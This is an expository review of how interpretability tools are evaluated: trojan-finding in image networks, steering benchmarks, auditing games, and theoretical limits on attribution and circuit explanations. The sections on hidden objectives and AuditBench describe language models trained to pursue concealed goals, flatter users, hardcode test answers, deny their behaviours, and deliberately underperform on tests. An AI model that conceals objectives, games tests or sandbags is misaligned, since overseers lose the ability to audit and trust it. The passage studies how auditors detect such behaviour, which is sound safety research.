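SAEBench mostly scores an SAE by examining its units. In a more practical test, the experimenter gives a method's output to a person or a language model, sets a task such as finding a planted fault, and counts how often they succeed. A fair test also needs another person or model to attempt the same task using only the network's inputs and outputs.

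### Finding a hidden trigger

Feature-synthesis methods generate their own images, whereas saliency maps can highlight only what is already in an image. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether these generated images help people find trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer.

One benchmark used a ResNet-50 with 12 trojans, planted by retraining the network briefly on ImageNet with a few altered or relabelled images. Four of the triggers were stickers. For example, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. Another four were styles, such as redrawing the whole picture in the texture of elephant skin. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". These worked on only 31 to 43 per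 cent of images.

A typical synthesis method inserts a random patch into many photographs at random positions, then uses the network's gradients to adjust the patch until the score for "bullfrog" rises. If a smiley face is an easy way to raise that score, the patch should start to look like one. "Robust feature-level adversaries" adjust the settings of an image generator instead of the pixels. SNAFUE, which Casper and colleagues introduced, searches for natural images whose activations resemble those of the synthetic patches and keeps the ones that best fool the network.

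The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine methods. For every trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and none generally worked for style trojans. The tenth group did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

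The same study tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task, using images that already contained the sticker. Most still struggled to mark the sticker better than an edge detector did.

The synthesis methods were also given the class that each trojan produced and, for triggers that worked on only one kind of image, the kind of image. Someone checking a real network wouldn't know which of its 1,000 classes to investigate. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find.

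Someone with access only to the network's outputs could solve the multiple-choice version by pasting each candidate sticker onto a few photographs. But outside a survey, nobody supplies the candidates. The pictures help by suggesting what to try, though the survey compared them only with guessing, not with a search that used outputs alone.

### Steering against a simple prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods for language models with the obvious alternative, a written prompt, on two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to recognise whether a text contains a concept. In steering, it has to make the model write about the concept, usually by changing the model's activations.

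The benchmark uses two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from published descriptions of SAE units. GPT-4o-mini generated texts that express each concept. The evaluation data also contain deliberately confusing texts that use a related word in another sense. Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For steering, each method gets ten ordinary instructions per concept. Five of them serve to choose how strongly to change the activations, and the other five provide the score. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

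$$S=\frac{3}{\dfrac1c+\dfrac1i+\dfrac1f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A fluent essay that ignores the concept therefore scores zero, as does incoherent text about the concept.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
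| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, unit chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction for both tasks.

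Prompting was clearly the best way to steer, and it needs no access to the model's activations. On detection, several methods did slightly better than prompting, but a classifier that counts words, without using activations, scored 0.914. Those methods scored so close to the classifier that the test reveals little about the model. Wu and colleagues note that the classifier exploits regularities in text written by a language model.

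A method can also be good at detecting concepts but poor at steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst at steering. Using labelled data to choose SAE units raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs often had a good detector in a different unit from the one with the matching description. But the chosen units steered no better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs did poorly partly because the descriptions tend to miss abstract concepts.

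### Whether better features close the gap

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench often steered with the wrong kind of unit. A unit that is active on a word may do little to make the model produce that word. In one of their examples, strongly amplifying a unit that was active on "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

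Their output score measures a unit's effect directly. They first use the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens that the unit's direction favours most. They then amplify the unit while the model reads "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked of those tokens, with rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of size |*V*|. The score is the resulting change in

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p .$$

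The "primary" unit scored almost zero. A unit for "hair" scored 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

The table shows the effect on Gemma-2-9B of keeping only units with an output score of at least 0.1. The figures for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting come from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
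| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, selected units | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Compared with a rerun without selection by Arad and colleagues, selection raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. They describe a two- to threefold improvement over the earlier scores, but much of it was already present in the rerun, including three quarters of the gain at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun may have scored higher because of different instructions or an unstable language-model judge.

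Selection also changes which concepts are scored, because a concept whose unit fails the filter drops out of the SAE average but still counts in the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts kept. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the area under this curve was 23.2 per cent larger with the paper's own filter than with no filter, and 30.5 per cent larger than with the output score. These figures imply that the output score did slightly worse than no filter in this setting.

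Other selection rules have given mixed results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) improved average steering scores on three models by choosing units according to their effect on the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the units most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best choice.

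Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They matched SAE units with the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches, up to 50 per site. On several sites, the chosen units steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference, which suggests that bad descriptions caused much of the original failure.

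Prompting still did better, although the paper's subtitle claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Prompting scores also rose with the new labels, so these concepts may have been easier to express. Choosing the best matches shows that some SAE units steer well, but there may be no such unit for the concept a user wants. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that was plainly about the concept.

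They consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison for steering, since Gemma was trained to follow instructions. Even so, someone who only wants text about baseball can ask for it. Steering is more useful for checking whether a unit labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball.

### Investigating a hidden objective

Prompting may be less effective when the model has learned to conceal the answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward model, which rates answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

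According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified the objective by inspecting active SAE features. But the experiment also included other techniques, some of which didn't require access to the model's activations. One of these prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. The three successes therefore don't show that any team needed an SAE, and four teams are too few to compare techniques.

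By contrast, in another auditing game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such a model may give ordinary wrong answers, so its outputs need not reveal that it could do better.

Human teams can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues instead used language-model agents to investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. AuditBench extends this approach to many models.

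### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of hardcoding answers to software tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. The combinations gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

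The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can always chat with the target model, and each experiment adds one tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and a language model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. With ten guesses, the agent can be right by chance, especially if the behaviour is a common fault such as flattery, so the difference between two tools' success rates is more informative than either rate alone. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs.

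| What the agent had | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Generated prompts for the model to write user messages | 53.2% |
| Generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outputs alone. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent receives the results. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it scored about 35 per cent, no better than with chat alone.

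Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession, and they lowered the rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on KTO-trained models. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next tokens, provided little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better.

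SAEs clearly helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In the version of this model that was easiest to audit, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, some of which related to AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with generated texts and in 15 of 16 with generated reply openings, and neither method requires the model's activations.

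The tools differ in the prompts they use as well as in whether they read activations or outputs. The SAE, logit-lens and activation-oracle tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the best output-based tools generated varied prompts that the agent could direct with a hint. One behaviour, excessive optimism towards researchers from the AI company Anthropic, might never appear in activations from generic prompts. Applying the SAEs to the varied prompts would show how much of the gap between the tools is due to the prompts.

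Generated texts also had an advantage on models trained on documents, succeeding 86.6 per cent of the time on those with the weaker concealment training. Asking a document-trained model to continue a document can make it reproduce the kind of text from which it learned the behaviour. On KTO-trained models that had learned from conversations, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

Useful evidence didn't always lead to a correct guess. For the model that hardcoded test answers, agents saw SAE features about the input and output formats of programming competitions but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty produced false admissions of faults, which agents then pursued. Sheshadri and colleagues call this shortfall the tool-to-agent gap. A low AuditBench score can therefore reflect a weak agent as well as an uninformative tool, and a more capable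 agent might learn more from the same features.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

All these results depend on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same behaviours in different ways. The three behaviours were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 small models with seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The most realistic method mixed the behaviour into the data for one stage of a model's original training.

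Models made in this way were often among the hardest to interpret. The behaviour was even harder to identify when a fresh model learned it from another model's answers. Activation oracles identified it 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models, but 16.3 per cent of the time in their students, and 5.6 per cent when the teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The students may have been harder to interpret because they never saw the unnatural style of the original training texts.

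Adding unrelated training data had no consistent effect. Of eight comparisons, the oracles were clearly less accurate with the added data in two, clearly more accurate in two and about the same in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the behaviour and the underlying model, so a method's good result on one planted behaviour is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

This study offers some evidence that activations can reveal more than outputs. A language model that read ordinary output samples from most of the models had almost no success guessing the behaviour, while activation oracles often found it. But the samples came from prompts that avoided the relevant topics, and an investigator who asked for dinner recipes might soon have noticed the Italian food. The main results also relied on comparing each model's activations with those of the model it was trained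 from, and someone auditing a new model may not have access to that earlier model.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) studied a set of clinical models with planted biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model put its bias into words and how often an agent without activation tools discovered it. An auditing benchmark full of models that often put their biases into words would therefore make chatting with a model look like a better auditing method than it is.

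Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use a system that searches a model's ordinary responses for unexpected behaviour rather than planting it, then edits the prompt to see what changes that behaviour. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them that way. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

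These experiments provide the correct answers for a prediction task. A language model receives the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues compared predictors that received only the conversation with predictors that could also use SAEs, activation oracles or a system that describes activations in words.

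None of the three tools improved the predictions on Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, and replacing the predictor with models from two other companies didn't change the result. The tools' outputs were sometimes useful, but misleading ones cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. When an edit did change the behaviour, the verbal descriptions included a causal link only 0.6 per cent of the time.

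The test excludes activation patching and steering, because a predictor that could intervene might run the experiment itself. It also starts with a behaviour already visible in the conversation, whereas an auditor may have to find a hidden one. The tools might still help auditors find hidden behaviours, but success on planted behaviours did not extend to predicting the causes of these natural ones.

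## What can be proved about the limits of such tests

The failures described so far involve particular methods, networks and datasets, so a better method might avoid them. Other limits are more general. Researchers have proved that certain kinds of explanation can't answer certain questions. In networks small enough to search completely, they have also counted how many rival explanations pass the same test.

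### Scores that add up

Integrated Gradients and SHAP share two properties. Both are complete, in the sense described earlier. With Φ<sub>*j*</sub> for the score of part *j* and an average over a set of baseline inputs *μ*, this means that

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

Both are also linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, as in *x*₁² + 3*x*₂, the score for *x*₁ must equal the score it would get from *x*₁² alone.

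Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that if a model could be any member of a rich enough class, no method with both properties can be relied on to beat guessing at questions about how the model behaves near a given input. To see why, suppose a lender's model rates applicants by income alone, an applicant's income is 1 in some unit, and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes income's score at *f*(1) − *f*(0). In one model, the output equals the income. In another, the output rises to 1.2 at an income of 0.8 and then falls, so that near the applicant it is 2 minus the income. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so income scores 1 in both. But a small pay rise would increase the applicant's rating under the first model and reduce it under the second.

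To make this precise, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who has to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", after seeing only the score. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem is

$$\text{Specificity}\le 1-\text{Sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing the second behaviour gives 0 and 1, so even the best use of the score is no better than ignoring it.

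The proof assumes that the input can vary over an interval and that the baseline lies at least partly outside it. It also assumes a class of models that can behave in the specified way inside the interval and be piecewise linear elsewhere, as ReLU networks can. One can then keep the behaviour near the input fixed and change the model further away to give the score any desired value. Purely linear models can't be changed like this, and their scores do reveal their behaviour.

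A worst case over all possible models may say little about the ones that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered averages over a simple family of models. Take *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution, an input of 1 and a baseline that is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8. The slope at the input is 2*a* − 1, while the score is 0.36*a* − 1, and the two have opposite signs for about 31 per cent of the models. (The published result gives a range of 25 to 50 per cent, but it seems to need a condition on the baseline's average. With a single baseline of 0.87, the signs differ only about 1 per cent of the time.)

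They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, though, and someone worried about a watermark needs to know about a whole region. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but these experiments don't measure how badly the methods do on them in practice.

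The theorem also doesn't make the scores wrong. In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2, Sundararajan and colleagues counted the gradient's score of 0 as a failure and Integrated Gradients' score of 1 as correct. But 0 is correct for a user who wants to know whether a small change in *x* would matter. A benchmark that rewards one of these answers will tend to penalise the other.

Users do mix up the two questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. A trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, so a theorem about inputs that vary over an interval may not cover this case. But a Shapley value averages a criterion's effect over combinations of the other criteria, so it can be zero when the criterion helps in some combinations and hurts in others.

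Their own advice is to state the question exactly and then put it to the model by running the model many times. Suppose the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least *ε* when the input moves by up to *δ*. By their formula, *n* random trials succeed with probability

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}.$$

For *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five trials are enough for a 92 per cent chance. For ten inputs that can all change at once, the same reliability takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Testing every pixel in a photograph would therefore take too long, but testing a specific suspicion about a few inputs is feasible.

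### Many circuits in one network

Claims about circuits have a different problem, because a network can contain more than one mechanism that is sufficient for a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two units *A* and *B* both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets one unit to zero and keeps the other, the output is still always correct, whichever unit is kept. *A* alone, *B* alone and the pair are therefore all perfect circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between *A* and *B*, which no simplicity rule can break because the units are interchangeable.

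In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ties in trained networks. Their main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network is small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits each still gave the right answers when everything outside the circuit was deleted.

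For each of these circuits, they then looked for logic gates that its units could be computing. A unit that adds the two inputs takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if anything above 0 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Either reading may fit, depending on what the other units supply. On average, each circuit had 535.8 sets of gates consistent with its activations, or 45,543 in total across all the circuits.

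Starting from the algorithm instead of the circuit also failed to identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and used interchange interventions to look for the intermediate steps inside the network. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different placements of those steps.

As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

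These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. XOR has only four distinct inputs (Méloux and colleagues added some noise to them), so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to about four, with no clear change after that.

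They also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, which have three units each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Attaching each one to all the earlier layers gives at least 3,209 valid circuits for the full network. This network is still far smaller than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be less severe in larger networks, though they want anyone who expects this to show why. Language models also have redundant pathways, which is one reason to doubt that the problem will shrink. *Dead Salmons* cites work in which removing one component failed to change a model's behaviour because others compensated.

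InterpBench's training penalises any component outside the chosen circuit that affects the output, which discourages this kind of redundancy. Its networks therefore come much closer to having a single correct circuit than ordinary networks may. In a hand-analysed language model, a circuit finder can lose points for returning a valid circuit that the human analysts did not choose.

Better interventions can remove some of the ties. In the example with two copies, researchers can set *A* to 1 while *X* is 0. The network then outputs 1, but a circuit made of *B* alone predicts 0. Of the possible circuits, only the pair predicts the network's output under all interventions of this kind. Finding the right interventions was easy here because the researchers had built the network. In a large model, a second pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which intervention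 will expose it.

### When the map does the work

Interchange interventions depend on a featurizer, and a flexible featurizer can create a match that isn't in the network. DAS limits this risk by using only a rotation of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the featurizer can be any invertible map. They proved that a network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

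- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose again that a network computes XOR. One layer has the activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the later layers output 1 for activations 2 and 3 and 0 for anything else. A researcher proposes that the network computes OR and AND, then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. The map can be a lookup table that labels each activation with its values for OR and AND, plus an extra label to distinguish 2 from 3, which have the same values.

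The researcher now copies AND from the input 11 into a run on 00. The labels become "OR false, AND true", a combination that no input produces and for which the algorithm outputs 0. The table's author can map this combination to any unused activation that makes the later layers output 0, such as 5. The swap then succeeds even though the later layers never used AND. Under the second assumption, the table can distinguish the inputs, and under the third, a suitable activation exists.

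In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the last assumption turned out to be unnecessary. They tested Pythia language models on the indirect object task, using an algorithm that stores the order in which the names appear. Their non-linear map, an invertible neural network, reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. It also found strong matches in fully trained models that were too small to have learned the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy followed the model's task accuracy much more closely.

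The choice of map can also change where a variable seems to be. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third. With a non-linear map, the difference between layers disappeared.

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and that map may amount to a memorised table. Sutter and colleagues found that their map failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. One algorithm for the small network stayed at about 50 per cent with every map they tried, probably because the non-linear map wasn't large enough. Testing on new entities, as RAVEL does in its Entity setting, is therefore a useful safeguard. A gain from a non-linear featurizer, like those in the 2025 MIB competition, is more convincing if it also holds for new entities.

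Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols do store information this way. A linear map might miss such variables in larger models too. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be. Researchers who work with probes debated the same question years earlier and never settled it.

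Using only linear maps doesn't fully prevent false pathways either, as the subspace patching illusion had already suggested. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can link unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper found that plain rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps, but the added flexibility made false pathways more likely.

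Even a perfect match between an algorithm and a network does not determine where each variable is located in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes agreement under interventions from a stricter relation, in which each variable in the algorithm has a separate block of the network.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit finders have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, with a stated error,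 a measure of uncertainty and a test against chance.

They begin by asking researchers to specify three things: the questions *q* that the explanation should answer and how often each one comes up (*μ*), the set of explanations allowed, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. If *q*(𝒞) is the network's true answer and *S<sub>e</sub>*(*q*) is the answer that explanation *e* predicts, the error of *e* is

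$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathcal C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Many existing scores fit this form. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus this error when the questions are swaps and each answer is scored as right or wrong. The task is called identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error. If several are tied, the paper recommends that researchers report all of them, not just the one their method returned.

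When at least one explanation is perfect, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations or leave it unchanged. This complicates the advice to narrow the question, because a narrower question is easier to answer correctly, but more explanations will answer it equally well.

The test against chance uses random versions of the network. The researcher applies the same method to *B* of them, calculates a score *T* for each, and compares these with the score for the real network:

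$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 12 do, *p* is 13/101, or about 0.13.

This test has been applied to linear probes for BERT, an early language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on random versions of BERT. Among probes for parts of speech, only those on the middle layers passed. As with the SAEs trained on an untrained Pythia model, much of the information was already in the words. In Pythia-160M, a probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places from the word embeddings alone. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model seems to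 add some geographical structure.

This makes the older randomisation tests more precise, but passing is only weak evidence that an explanation is right. The paper's claim that no dead salmons can remain after the test is too strong, because a 5 per cent threshold lets through up to one random network in twenty. The test also gives no basis for choosing between *A* and *B* in the two-copy network, since both are real. The authors accept that passing is a low bar and that better measures of uncertainty don't resolve ties by themselves.

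The amount of computation required is a weaker objection. For methods applied after training, researchers can use comparisons that need less computation, such as randomly rotating a layer's activations or resetting one block of weights, and 20 comparisons are enough to reach a *p*-value below 0.05. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

### Whether there is one right mechanism

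Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for a single correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects to the idea of "ground truth" features and argues for explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of the same thing for different purposes. A biologist, for example, can describe a heart as a pump or as a collection of muscle cells without deciding which description is true. When a larger SAE splits one concept into several narrower ones, researchers often treat this as a fault because they assume that only one division is correct. On the pluralist view, units for "dog" and for separate breeds could both be right.

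Researchers haven't agreed on what a correct explanation would be. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the open problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that different researchers explain networks through neurons, learned features or steering directions, and asks what any one result establishes about a mechanism.

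*Dead Salmons* takes a middle position. People may choose different questions and kinds of explanation, but once they have chosen, the network determines which explanation has the lowest error. Someone who believes that a network has one true algorithm can accept this too, since they would still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

Pluralism works best for explanations at different levels of detail. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted are harder to reconcile, because they describe the same behaviour at the same level. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. But rival circuits often make the same predictions only for the tests that somebody has run. In the two-copy network, "the output comes from *A*" correctly predicts what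 happens when *A* is set to 1 while *X* is 0, and "the output comes from *B*" does not. The first explanation fails when *B* is set to 1 instead.

Either circuit will do if a researcher only wants to predict the output on ordinary inputs. But Lee and colleagues want to use explanations for debugging, which requires a stable component and a predictable effect when someone changes it. If a developer deletes *A* to remove an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour will remain, even though *A* passed the test as a perfect circuit.
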